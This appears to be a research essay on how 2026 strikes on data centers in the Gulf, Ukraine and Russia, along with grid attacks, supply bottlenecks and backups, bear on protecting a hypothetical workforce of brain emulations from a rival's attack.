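Iran hit the data centers with a small share of its firepower. It launched thousands of missiles and drones at targets in the UAE and Bahrain, and defenders intercepted the vast majority. The Georgia Tech article counts four that struck data centers. Its author, a doctoral student of technology and international security, suspects the sites may have been targets of convenience, hit because they were large, fragile and without air defenses of their own.

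Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the role of data centers in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence tasks, but no outsider has established whether the strikes affected any of it. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, says it is highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these particular buildings handled military work. On that view, the strikes were mostly a message to countries that support the US military.

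A few hits caused months of disruption to Amazon's computing in the Gulf, even though Iran was not trying to shut all of it down. A rival that believed it was losing a research race to an emulation workforce would have a much stronger motive to disable every important site and to strike again during repairs. It would probably also face better defenses, because the workforce's owner would know that its sites were worth attacking.

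### MiroHost and the value of preparation

Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026). The institute thought that Russia was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield. Russia's defense ministry said that the sites processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. Mehr News' *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش* repeats this claim without independent evidence. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that the attacks cut off internet access for 100,000 households. At least one company in Ukraine had prepared for an attack.

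On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data center of MiroHost, a company that hosts websites and registers internet domain names. The science journalist Chris Stokel-Walker explains in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів* that only about one client in twenty was affected, because MiroHost had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to back up its Ukrainian equipment.

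MiroHost lost a whole building but kept about 95 percent of its clients in service because its spare machines were in NATO countries that Russia was not attacking. Amazon's Bahrain region failed completely after damage to two zones because the company's nearest spare machines were within 100 kilometers and exposed to the same enemy.

An emulation project could copy this arrangement, but it would need far more hardware. A typical website can run on part of one ordinary server, while each emulation needs about 20,000 H100s. To protect ten emulations completely, a state would have to keep 200,000 chips available in another country and trust that country with the minds of its best scientists.

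### Three Yandex sites in four nights

Ukraine retaliated on the night of 7–8 October against Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine and a large cloud business. Drones hit its data center at Sasovo, in the Ryazan region, and started a fire, and Yandex shut the site down. At first the company coped fairly well. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Yandex moved work to its other data centers the same day, although customers had trouble starting new virtual machines. The monitoring group NetBlocks measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70 percent of normal.

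The following night drones damaged part of the Kaluga site, and on 11 October they hit a third site, in Vladimir. By then Yandex was short of spare capacity for moving work between sites. The company said that Vladimir had shut down completely and that "the remaining infrastructure is unstable". Yandex has six data centers in Russia, according to Antoniuk (2026), *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, so Ukraine had hit half of them in four nights. After the second strike, Yandex added a clause to its user agreement that excludes liability for outages from drone strikes and shelling, according to 1news.az's *Yandex lost some Cloud customer data after strikes*.

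The three sites lie a few hundred kilometers apart, farther than the zones in an Amazon region. That distance would protect Yandex from almost any accident, but it made little difference against drones that could reach all three.

People still disagree about how badly Ukraine's attacks damaged Yandex. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, said in mid-October that nobody really knew (mitk.am, *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր Ռուսաստանի*, 2026). He inferred that the damage was significant because two of the sites were still offline. He expected the equipment to be difficult to replace, since Russia has to import most of it under sanctions and while world demand is high.

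Yandex said in November that it had restored access to 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data and permanently lost the other 2.84 percent, because equipment was damaged and those customers had made no backups. *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* (Tom's Hardware) adds that customers who had used the company's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex has since made backups the default for new virtual machines and opened another zone, without saying where it is.

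President Volodymyr Zelensky suggested that the strikes had also reduced the activity of Russian bots on social media. The internet company Cloudflare examined traffic from Yandex's networks and doubted this. Nearly all the traffic lost from the search network came from programs that index web pages. The cloud network had carried other automated activity, including scans for security weaknesses, but Cloudflare warned that a drop in traffic does not prove that malicious operations have stopped.

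### What happened to the supercomputers

The part of the Yandex case most relevant to emulations is the three supercomputers the company used to train AI models. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* places two of them, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, at Sasovo and the third, Galushkin, at Vladimir. They run on Nvidia A100s, the generation of AI chips before the H100. Connor Martin expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because Russia could not easily replace the chips, according to his 16 October analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

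Yandex later said that the supercomputers at two of the sites were unharmed and that it had moved them elsewhere, according to 24 Chasa's *"Яндекс" загубила безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките*, which cites Reuters. If TechRadar has the locations right, those two sites held all three supercomputers. No outsider has confirmed Yandex's statement, and the company has an obvious interest in making the damage look small. It also did not say whether the machines were running again.

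If the statement is true, a strike can shut down a data center without destroying its most valuable chips, and the owner can truck them to another building within weeks. That would make emulations less vulnerable, since chips are among the hardest parts of a site to replace. But Yandex's machines were small, with a combined peak speed of about 70 petaflops. At the H100 speed used for the brain estimates, that equals roughly a thousand H100s, a tenth of the lowest estimate for running one emulation. The owner of a damaged emulation campus would have to move hundreds of thousands of chips and find another gigawatt of power and cooling for them.

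Ukrainian drones next attacked a large Sberbank data center in the Saratov region on 14 October. Martin describes it as under construction. A senior executive at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, said the attack had not affected operations, which is plausible if the building was not yet in use. LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026) nevertheless lists problems with Sberbank's services and its AI model GigaChat in October, but does not show which attack caused them.

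LB.ua, a Ukrainian outlet, counts 12 large data centers belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and the social media company VK, and says Ukraine hit six of them in October, while TechRadar says it hit about five. LB.ua also argues that Ukraine's strikes had a greater effect than Russia's because Russian digital services are more centralized. LB.ua is covering its own country's war, so its claims of success deserve some caution, but MiroHost's experience somewhat supports the centralization argument.

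### Fewer investors for the Gulf

The strikes on Amazon also put future data centers in doubt. Two days after the first strikes, Jones (2026) wrote in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* that Gulf states had spent billions of dollars on AI infrastructure and offered companies land and cheap energy. Six Gulf states have pledged over two trillion dollars in AI-related investments in partnership with the United States, according to the CNN report. Helima Croft, a strategist at the investment bank RBC Capital Markets, told CNN that the attacks and threats were undermining confidence in the region.

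The largest project at risk is a planned campus in Abu Dhabi, which was to cover ten square miles and draw five gigawatts, enough to run about 180 emulations at 28 megawatts each. It includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data center that OpenAI and several other companies are backing at a cost of about $30 billion. In April, Iran threatened to annihilate it. In September, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the UAE was revising its plans because of the Iranian attacks.

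Martin points to the rising cost of war insurance and argues that no cloud company in the Gulf can credibly promise customers that the disruptions will not happen again. Amazon has stayed, and says it is replacing equipment in the UAE and remains committed to its customers in Bahrain. Iran has continued to make threats. In October its security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed, and in early December the same office had a list of American economic targets in the region, according to TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026).

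A state building an emulation workforce could face similar trouble before it ran its first emulation. Private companies would supply much of the money and many of the chips, and after one successful strike on a neighboring site, they might withdraw or insist on safer locations. A government that paid for everything itself could ignore the insurance market, but it would still have to decide whether to keep building within the enemy's range.

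### From cloud sites to an emulation campus

Most of the damaged buildings ran ordinary cloud services, which customers could move elsewhere fairly easily. A bank that loses its servers in Bahrain can rent others in Frankfurt the same day if it has a copy of its data. An emulation can move only to a site with tens of thousands of suitable chips close together, and those chips will probably be busy with other work. After a similar strike, emulations would therefore probably be offline longer than Amazon's customers were, unless the emulations' owner could take over other large AI sites.

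A larger campus is probably harder to shut down completely. Nobody has yet attacked one anywhere near a gigawatt, but such a campus has many buildings, and a fire in one hall might stop only one or two of its 36 emulations, provided that the power and cooling for the rest survived. Of the three Yandex sites attacked, only Kaluga, which the company calls its largest, did not shut down completely. This is weak evidence that size helps, because it is a single example and Kaluga may have received fewer or less accurate hits.

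All the attacked sites were also close to a war. Iran could reach the Gulf with cheap drones, and Ukraine could reach central Russia. Most of the world's large AI data centers are in the United States, thousands of kilometers from any likely enemy, where an attacker would need intercontinental weapons or people on the ground. The 2026 cases provide almost no evidence about how such an attack would go, but they are more relevant to a state that houses its emulations within range of a hostile neighbor.

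International law would probably protect an emulation campus less than it protects a commercial cloud. According to mitk.am, Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI said that the Ukrainian strikes probably violated international humanitarian law, and he called this a great risk because people around the world increasingly depend on digital services. Kubo Mačák, an expert on that law, said that a data center counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Lawyers can dispute whether a data center that runs banking and taxi software meets this test. A campus where emulated engineers design weapons would meet it much more clearly, so its owner could not expect a rival to hold back on legal grounds.

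## Loss of power, cooling and connections

A rival could also stop an emulation campus without hitting its computers, by cutting off something the campus needs from outside. Power loss and water from firefighting caused part of the damage at Amazon's sites in the Gulf. An attack on outside supplies leaves the chips intact, so if the owner has recent snapshots, the emulations can resume when the power returns. The length of the delay depends on what failed and how fast someone can replace it.

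### What a large site needs

| Supply | How long the site runs without it | Time to repair or replace |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Minutes on batteries, then about two days on diesel | Hours or days for a line, weeks for a badly damaged substation |
| Large transformers | As above, unless there are spares | One to four years for a new one |
| Switchgear | As above | About ten months |
| On-site gas turbines | As long as the grid or backup generators can take over | Five years or more for a new order |
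| Cooling | Minutes | Hours for a fault, months for a destroyed plant |
| Water | Hours or days, depending on the tanks | Hours or days for a burst main |
| Fiber links | Indefinitely, but in isolation | Hours or days on land, weeks under the sea |
| Chips | Work on the lost chips stops at once | Months, longer in a shortage |

When the grid fails, batteries carry the load for a few minutes while generators start. Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026) reported that most operators use diesel generators, and that fighting in the Middle East had raised diesel prices by up to 40 percent in the United States and 80 percent elsewhere. Kelly's *The Diesel Dilemma Series* puts the typical fuel supply on site at 48 hours. Kelly's company sells gas generators, so he has a reason to point out the limits of diesel, but two days is a common planning figure.

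Transformers are the slowest part of a grid connection to replace. They step the high voltage of transmission lines down to a level the site can use, and manufacturers build the large ones to order. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) put the average wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for a power transformer and 44 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that connects and disconnects circuits. Analysts at the consulting firm PwC gave waits of up to four years for the largest units, according to pv magazine (2026). In Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*, Patrick Tarver, a broker with his own commercial interest in the market, denied that there was any shortage and said he could deliver a standard unit 12 to 14 months after a customer approved the drawings.

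Much of the wait for a new transformer is time spent in a queue. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* reports that delivery times grew from under a year to more than four years, and the factory work itself is unlikely to have become four times slower. A government at war could take a transformer meant for another customer or remove one from a less important substation. It could do this a few times, but probably not for every campus at once, because only two American plants make the large units these campuses need.

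Cooling fails much faster than power. A rack of AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, according to Vogt and Kollars's Modern War Institute article. If its cooling loop holds 200 kilograms of water and the pumps keep running but nothing removes the heat, the water warms by 20 degrees Celsius in under three minutes. The servers then shut themselves down to avoid damage. In November 2025 a cooling fault at a data center near Chicago halted trading on the CME futures exchange for about ten hours before it resumed at the same site.

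Many data centers evaporate water to cool their equipment. Removing a gigawatt of heat this way takes about 35 million liters (over nine million gallons) of water a day. Vogt and Kollars report that some large data centers already use up to five million gallons a day. Designers can avoid this dependence on water with sealed loops and large fans, which use more electricity.

A campus that loses its fiber links keeps running, and its emulations can still talk to each other and work on what they have. But they cannot receive new data, run experiments in outside laboratories or send out results, and their owner cannot copy new snapshots to another site. Crews usually splice a cable on land within days, but repairs at sea take longer. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025) cites a 2006 earthquake off Taiwan that broke many undersea cables, which took 49 days to repair. The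 delay would matter most to a state that had put its spare capacity overseas.

### Bombing a national grid

The idea of defeating an industrial country through its power supply is older than computers. The *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war's results, concluded that the Allies had neglected Germany's power system as a target. Planners had debated an attack and decided against it, partly because they believed that Germany could make up losses in one area by switching power from another. German records showed that they were wrong, because the system had been short of capacity since the beginning of the war. German officials had worried in secret meetings that the Allies would notice. The Survey calculated that the loss of 45 large plants would have removed almost 40 percent of capacity, and the loss of 95 plants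 more than half. It thought that losses on this scale would have seriously reduced war production.

Russia's campaign against Ukraine's power system comes close to a test of that judgment, which nobody could check in 1945. The campaign began on 10 October 2022 with a strike by 84 cruise missiles and 24 drones, according to UNN's *Four Years of Energy Warfare* (2026). Russia first concentrated on substations and lines, then turned to power plants. IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) says Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts of capacity that could run on demand before the invasion, lost 19 in the first year to occupation and damage, and was down to 12 after the attacks of spring 2024. Ukraine restored some of this capacity, and Russia hit the repaired plants again. The Trypilska power plant, destroyed in 2024, had only recently reopened when 19 drones severely damaged it in September 2025.

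The following winter was the worst of the war. Attacks damaged or destroyed about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, more than half of what had been available, according to *Racing against the next winter* (2026) by the Warsaw research center OSW. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) estimates that conventional plants could supply only 10.5 to 12 gigawatts against a peak demand of 18. In December, the energy company DTEK reported outages of up to 20 hours a day, according to OSW's *A devastating blow to Kyiv's energy infrastructure* (2025). On 8 February, outages averaged almost 12 hours across the regions surveyed.

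Even so, Ukraine's grid never failed completely. By early March outages averaged less than two hours a day, and the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) reported that crews had partially restored 3.5 gigawatts. Stubbe and colleagues credit air defenses, stocks of spare parts and repair crews, who often had transmission equipment working again within hours or days. More than 300 energy workers have died since 2022. Unlike wartime Germany, Ukraine could also import electricity, which covered about a fifth of its consumption over the winter.

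OSW notes that drones carry too little explosive to destroy large facilities, and that crews can usually repair the damage they do within about a dozen hours. But ballistic missiles can destroy a power plant, and Ukraine could stop them only with its scarce Patriot missiles.

The attacks continue. Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* (2026) describes strikes across ten regions on 3 November that halted three thermal plants. Ten days later, parts of the country had blackouts lasting all day, as Zoria (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s grid operator kept all-day blackouts in parts of the country*. DTEK restored power to a record of nearly eight million households that month, according to UA.News' *DTEK Set a Record* (2026), and it has had to repair some facilities dozens of times. But spare parts for Kyiv's Soviet-era plants are running low, according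 to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter* (2026).

Blackouts like these would slow an emulation workforce without removing its speed advantage. With power for 12 hours a day, an emulation running at five times human speed still experiences 60 hours a day. With power for only four hours, it experiences 20, which is more than any human researcher works in a day. The true figures would be lower, because restarting after each interruption would take time and frequent power cuts wear out equipment.

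Who gets power first matters more than these averages. A one-gigawatt campus would have needed about a tenth of the power Ukraine had left in its worst winter, and the government would have had to take it from hospitals and heating. Peacetime rules can give data centers lower priority, as in Texas, where a 2025 law requires new data centers and other very large users to accept disconnection in a grid emergency. A government that believed its emulations were winning a war would presumably cut off other users first. The United States also has over a thousand gigawatts of generating capacity, so an enemy that tried to cut power to its campuses by destroying power plants would need a far larger campaign than Russia's.

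### One substation at a time

A campus usually draws its power through one or two substations. A rival could stop the campus by attacking these, which is easier than attacking dozens of power plants to black out the country.

In April 2013 gunmen shot at Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation, near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 large transformers. The damage cost about $15 million and took 27 days to repair. The grid operator avoided a major blackout by bringing in power by other routes. In December 2022 someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, where no other routes were available, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some for four days.

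The same weakness exists on a larger scale in Troieshchyna, a district of Kyiv with 260,000 inhabitants that depends on a single high-voltage substation and one power plant. Stubbe and colleagues found that supply was especially difficult in such places. A data center campus served by one substation would be as exposed, however much power the rest of the country had.

Repairs at Metcalf and in Ukraine took much less time than getting new transformers does, because crews could patch most of the equipment or replace it from stock. A rival with heavier weapons could destroy transformers outright. Stubbe and colleagues call spare parts for transformers and switchgear one of the main bottlenecks in Ukraine's response. A data center's owner could prepare by storing spares away from the site.

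### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the atmosphere produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics and drive strong currents through long power lines. In July 1962, an American test 400 kilometers above the Pacific knocked out some 300 street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away.

American assessments of what such a pulse would do today differ widely. A commission set up by Congress warned in 2008 of a long-lasting collapse of the grid and everything that relies on it. Its chairman, William Graham, told a House committee that year that an estimate of up to 90 percent of Americans dying within a year was in the right range. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, published a three-year study conducted with the Department of Energy. It found that one explosion could black out several states but not the whole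 country, and would destroy few large transformers.

The commission and the institute disagree partly about the strength of the pulse. For its slow component, which threatens transformers, the commission recommended planning for 85 volts per kilometer of line, while the institute assumed less than half of that. Most military data on this are secret. The utilities would have to pay for any protection, which gives them an interest in a low estimate.

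For an emulation workforce, the fast component of the pulse is the greater worry because it could damage chips and cooling controls at many sites at once, causing lasting losses rather than a pause. Spacing sites apart would help little within the affected area. Neither study tested anything like a modern AI cluster. Metal buildings and fiber cables would give some protection, but how much is unknown. The attacker would also have to detonate a nuclear weapon over a rival's territory and risk retaliation.

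### Power plants on the campus

According to pv magazine, companies that build AI campuses increasingly install their own generators, mainly because grid connections take so long. Vogt and Kollars describe a proposed campus in Utah with a nine-gigawatt gas plant and its own pipeline. Such a campus could keep running through a failure of the public grid, so an attacker would gain nothing by destroying distant substations.

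The campus would depend on gas instead. It can store diesel in tanks, but few sites could store days of gas for a gigawatt of turbines, so a break in the pipeline would stop the turbines within hours unless they could burn another fuel. The gas system also has weak points far from the campus. In October 2025, Russian strikes on compressor and treatment stations cut Ukraine's gas production by 40 to 60 percent, though quick repairs limited the fall in output for the whole year to about 7 percent, according to OSW. Gas supply also depends partly on the grid, since many wells and compressors run on electricity. In the Texas winter storm of February 2021, power cuts and frozen equipment reduced the state's gas production by almost half.

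Gas turbines are harder to replace than the lines that feed them. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) reports that lead times grew from two years just after the pandemic to five or more, and that Mitsubishi was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034. Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) reports that GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031. By October, the company expected to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract at the end of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *GE Vernova wächst weiter rasant* (2026). Siemens Energy had no free capacity until fiscal 2028, according to S&P Global. A government could get turbines ahead of other buyers, as it could with transformers.

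A data center that generates its own power loses less to a single hit if it has many small turbines rather than a few big ones. If three big turbines supply a gigawatt, one hit removes a third of the power, enough to run 12 of the 36 emulations. With 30 small ones spread over the grounds, one hit removes enough to run about one emulation. Small turbines burn more fuel per unit of electricity, but an owner who fears attack might well accept that. The safest design also keeps the grid connection, so that an attacker has to disable both it and the turbines.

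### Insiders and suppliers

Insiders have caused some of the longest interruptions without using weapons. In August 2014, someone inside the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium sabotaged the main turbine of its fourth reactor. The reactor stayed offline for more than four months, and investigators never identified the culprit. American officials later said that an insider may also have been involved in the 2013 rifle attack on the Metcalf substation in California.

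Former staff can do harm remotely. In 2018 a former Cisco engineer deleted 456 of the technology company's virtual machines, which shut down more than 16,000 customer accounts for up to two weeks and cost the company about $2.4 million. Outside hackers have done similar things. Rough cites a report that Ukrainian hackers destroyed 300 terabytes of data at a Russian data center in April 2024. Such attacks destroy files but leave the hardware working, so backups that the intruder cannot reach are a good defense.

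Ten campuses that use the same cooling controllers could all fail on the same day because of their supplier, even if they are thousands of kilometers apart. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was an accident, and most of the machines were working again within days, but a hostile supplier could do the same on purpose. Hardware carries a similar risk. In September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon and Syria after Israel had tampered with them before Hezbollah bought them.

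Suppliers can also lengthen an outage by refusing to sell. China makes over 70 percent of the world's transformer steel, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, and it has restricted exports of some minerals that data centers need. A state at war with China would have to repair its transformers without that steel.

These cases are better evidence for delays at single sites than for the defeat of a whole workforce. A saboteur inside one campus can shut it down for months, but to stop the whole workforce a rival would need saboteurs in ten or more campuses, all undiscovered until they acted together.

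### A gigawatt campus without its transformers

Suppose a one-gigawatt campus runs 36 emulations at 5x, which do 180 researcher-years of work per calendar year. A rival destroys all the transformers that connect the campus to the grid, and replacements take a year to arrive. A year is close to Tarver's figure and shorter than Wood Mackenzie's. The campus has enough generators to carry its full load and enough diesel to run them for two days.

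A two-megawatt generator at full load burns 141.9 gallons of fuel an hour, according to the tank supplier Western Global. Five hundred of them burn about 71,000 gallons an hour, so the two-day reserve is 3.4 million gallons. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* estimates that a 500-megawatt site would need over 200 truckloads every two days. This campus would need over 200 every day.

The table shows how much work the owner loses in the first year if it cannot restart the emulations anywhere else.

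| What happens after the attack | Time without full power | Researcher-years lost, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No more fuel arrives, and new transformers take a year | 363 days | 179 |
| The government finds replacements within 60 days | 58 days | 29 |
| Crews repair the old transformers in 27 days, as at Metcalf | 25 days | 12 |
| The attack destroys only one of four transformers, with no spare | 357 days at three-quarters power | 44 |
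| Tankers keep arriving | None | 0 |

In the fourth case the diesel lasts eight days, because the generators have to supply only a quarter of the load. If the owner had installed a fifth transformer, the site could lose one and the other four would still carry the full load.

An owner in a race would gladly pay to run the campus on diesel. At five dollars a gallon, the fuel would cost about $8.5 million a day, while the computing time of the campus's 700,000 or so chips is worth about $34 million a day at two dollars per chip-hour. But backup generators are rarely built to run for a year without a break, and a rival who had destroyed the transformers could also attack the roads, the tankers or the generators.

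In all five cases the chips survive, and each emulation can resume from its last saved state the day power returns. If the attack had also burned the computer halls, the owner would need another 700,000 chips and a place to house them before new transformers were of any use.

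## What a strike destroys and what backups save

Baum's warning that a few big bombs could wipe out a population of emulations combines four different losses. When an emulation campus burns down, its work stops, and each emulation loses whatever it has experienced since its last snapshot. Anyone whose only copies were on the campus is permanently lost. The owner also loses the chips, which take months or longer to replace.

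A snapshot stored in another city saves the person and limits the lost experience to hours or days, but the emulation cannot resume its research until the owner has hardware to run it on. Unless the owner can use other existing machines, that means waiting for new chips. Amazon's customers in the Gulf could restart from their backups because Amazon had machines to rent them in other regions.

Backups are also far cheaper than spare hardware. Storing one emulation, about 4 petabytes, would cost about $1 million a year at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month. Keeping 20,000 chips idle for it would cost about $350 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. A state that can afford to run emulations can easily afford several copies of each, so premise 4, that the owner cannot restore the work in time, depends mainly on whether the owner has spare chips.

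### Copying an emulation to another site

Nobody has ever sent an emulation over a network, so these transfer times are calculated from data size and link speed. A 4-petabyte state takes about nine hours to send at one terabit per second and nearly four days at 100 gigabits per second. If engineers have deleted enough synapses to fit the emulation on 20,000 chips, its state is 1.6 petabytes and takes three and a half hours at one terabit per second. A full campus of 36 emulations has 144 petabytes to send, which would take 13 days at that speed. But a single modern pair of optical fibers can carry over 20 terabits per second, enough to send full copies of all 36 every day.

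The owner can save time by sending only what has changed since the last backup, as ordinary backup programs do. If 1 percent of the state has changed, the owner sends 40 terabytes per emulation, which takes about five minutes at one terabit per second. Copies of the same engineer would also share most of their state, so the owner could store that part once.

No one knows how much of a brain's state changes in a day. If neurons fire once a second, the average synapse receives 86,400 spikes in a subjective day, and each one alters the variables that track the synapse's recent use. A byte-by-byte comparison would therefore show that almost everything had changed. Most of these variables return to normal within seconds, and an emulation could probably restart without them. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients still have their memories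 when they wake, so lasting memories don't seem to depend on continuous activity. The owner needs to know how many synapses change their lasting strength in a day, but biologists can't measure this across a whole brain because the methods that show every synapse require dead tissue and so capture each brain only once.

The amount of experience at risk depends on the emulation's speed and how often its owner copies it. The table assumes that each copy arrives instantly.

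| Time between copies | Most an emulation can lose at 5x | Most it can lose at 1,000x | Link needed to send 4 petabytes in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 days | 2.7 years | 0.37 terabits per second |
| 1 hour | 5 hours | 42 days | 8.9 terabits per second |
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 17 hours | 530 terabits per second |

A copy that takes nine hours to transfer is nine hours out of date when it arrives, so an emulation backed up daily can lose up to 33 hours, or almost seven subjective days at 5x.

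Hanson's archive copies, made every five subjective minutes, would be a minute apart in real time at 5x speed and a third of a second apart at 1,000x. Engineers could save copies outside the campus that often only if they sent just the changes since the last copy, and those changes were small. Copies on the campus are quick to make and protect against a crash, but not against a bomb. A last-minute rescue would also depend on small changes. An intercontinental missile gives about half an hour's warning. In that time, a 20-terabit-per-second link can carry 125 terabytes for each of 36 emulations, or 3 percent of each one's state.

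The loss to the owner looks smaller than the table suggests. With daily copies, a strike erases about one calendar day of work at any speed. For 36 emulations at 5x, that is half a researcher-year, out of the 180 they complete each year. Some of that work would survive, because reports, designs and code are small enough to send out every minute, and a restored scientist could read her own notes. But an emulation running at 1,000x would lose nearly three years of its life in that calendar day, so fast emulations need much more frequent copies.

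### How long the work stays stopped

To restart the work, the owner has to find free chips, bring the snapshots to them, load the emulations and check that they behave normally. Loading could take only 16 seconds if each chip reads its 80 gigabytes from a nearby disk at five gigabytes per second. The difficult part is getting thousands of chips ready to run a program they were not running the day before.

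PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, had 4 petabytes of data, about as much as one emulation. When Russia invaded in 2022, the bank considered trucking its servers to a safer place or shutting down its services, but decided to move to Amazon's cloud. According to a case study by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the bank moved its main data center in less than 43 days and kept a full backup at its second one, which took another six months to move. A 100-gigabit link could have carried the data in four days, so most of the time must have gone into getting hundreds of applications and 9,000 virtual machines to work on AWS, which fewer than ten of the bank's IT staff knew how to build on.

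An emulation should be easier to move than a bank's computer systems, since it is one large program running on thousands of similar chips. Its owner could also practice the move. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* describes a test of whether Estonia's critical government services could switch to another location and back. No one has tried such a switch with a program that occupies 20,000 chips.

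The next table shows how much work the owner of a one-gigawatt campus would lose in each case. The third delay is PrivatBank's, and the others are assumptions.

| Where the emulations restart | Delay | Researcher-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| On idle chips that already have the snapshots | 1 day | 0.5 |
| On chips taken from other work, after rehearsals | 1 week | 3.5 |
| On chips taken from other work, without preparation | 43 days | 21 |
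| On new chips in a new building | 1 year | 180 |

An idle reserve for the whole campus is the quickest option but also the most expensive, at about $12.6 billion a year. Switching the chips off would save only about a twentieth of this, because electricity is a small part of the cost. The owner could reduce the cost by sharing one reserve among many campuses. An empty eleventh campus, for example, would add only a tenth to the total cost of ten. But it could replace only one lost campus, and a rival that can destroy one can probably destroy three, or hit the reserve itself.

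Taking chips from other users after an attack would be cheaper. Replacing a campus of 36 emulations would require 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.6 percent of the 20.2 million that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Five average AI data centers could house that many chips. Replacing ten campuses would require 36 percent of the worldwide stock, and much of that stock is in other countries or in sites too small to run even one emulation. A government could therefore probably replace one or two campuses this way, but not the whole workforce.

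Even for one campus, the government would have to take the chips from other users. The 20,000 chips that run one emulation could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once, and by then hospitals, banks and the armed forces may depend on such models. A state in an all-out race may already have taken most of these chips to run more emulations. Its reserve would then be the chips running its own less important projects.

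An owner who can restart only some of the emulations can choose which ones. If a strike destroys half the hardware, the weapons team can keep working while the people studying long-term questions stay stored on disk, or the two groups can take turns. Running all of them more slowly would not help, because an emulation at 1x needs as many chips as one at 5x. With half as many researchers at work, the owner would still lose less than half of the work it most wanted.

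### Keeping copies abroad

Estonia planned in peacetime for the loss of its own territory. In 2007 a cyberattack shut down government, bank and media websites there, and the country had no paper records to fall back on. In 2015 Estonia began work on a "data embassy", a data center in Luxembourg that it fully controls and that has the same immunity as a physical embassy. According to the German broadcaster DW, the data embassy is meant to let Estonia keep operating from abroad in a war or natural disaster.

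Estonia and Luxembourg signed the agreement on 20 June 2017. According to the OECD, the site belongs to Luxembourg's government and holds Estonian records including the land, population and business registers. A fact sheet from e-Estonia (2020), the country's showcase for digital government, put the number of datasets at ten. e-Estonia's *Data Embassy* adds that the site can run the most critical services as well as store backups. A land register runs on a few servers, so Estonia could do both cheaply. Storing backups of emulations in Luxembourg would also be cheap, but each emulation that had to keep running there would need another 28 megawatts.

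Ukrainian law required the government to keep its data on servers inside the country until parliament changed the law on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's invasion. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that an early Russian missile attack targeted a government data center. The government had to improvise, and within ten weeks it had moved many of its most important systems to data centers across Europe.

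On the day of the invasion, a Thursday, an AWS manager and Ukraine's ambassador in London handwrote a list of the data to save first. It included the population register and property, tax and bank records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022). Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* says rugged storage devices reached Kraków by Saturday morning and Ukraine by early Sunday. By November 2023, 161 state registries and 15 petabytes of government data were in the cloud, according to Nextgov's *How a push to the cloud helped a Ukrainian bank keep faith* (2023).

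Microsoft and Amazon sell the service that these accounts praise, but the Ukrainian government did keep working under bombardment. Its experience shows that a government can get its essential data out in weeks, even when it starts late. But an emulation workforce would have much more data to move. Fifteen petabytes would hold four emulations, and a workforce of 360 would need almost a hundred times as much unless its members had most of their data in common.

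Ukraine's data was safe from Russian missiles because it was in countries that Russia did not attack, as were MiroHost's spare machines in 2026. Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022) quotes Ukraine's digital minister as saying in late 2022 that "Russian missiles can't destroy the cloud," but Iranian drones have since put Amazon's cloud in Bahrain out of service for months.

### Theft

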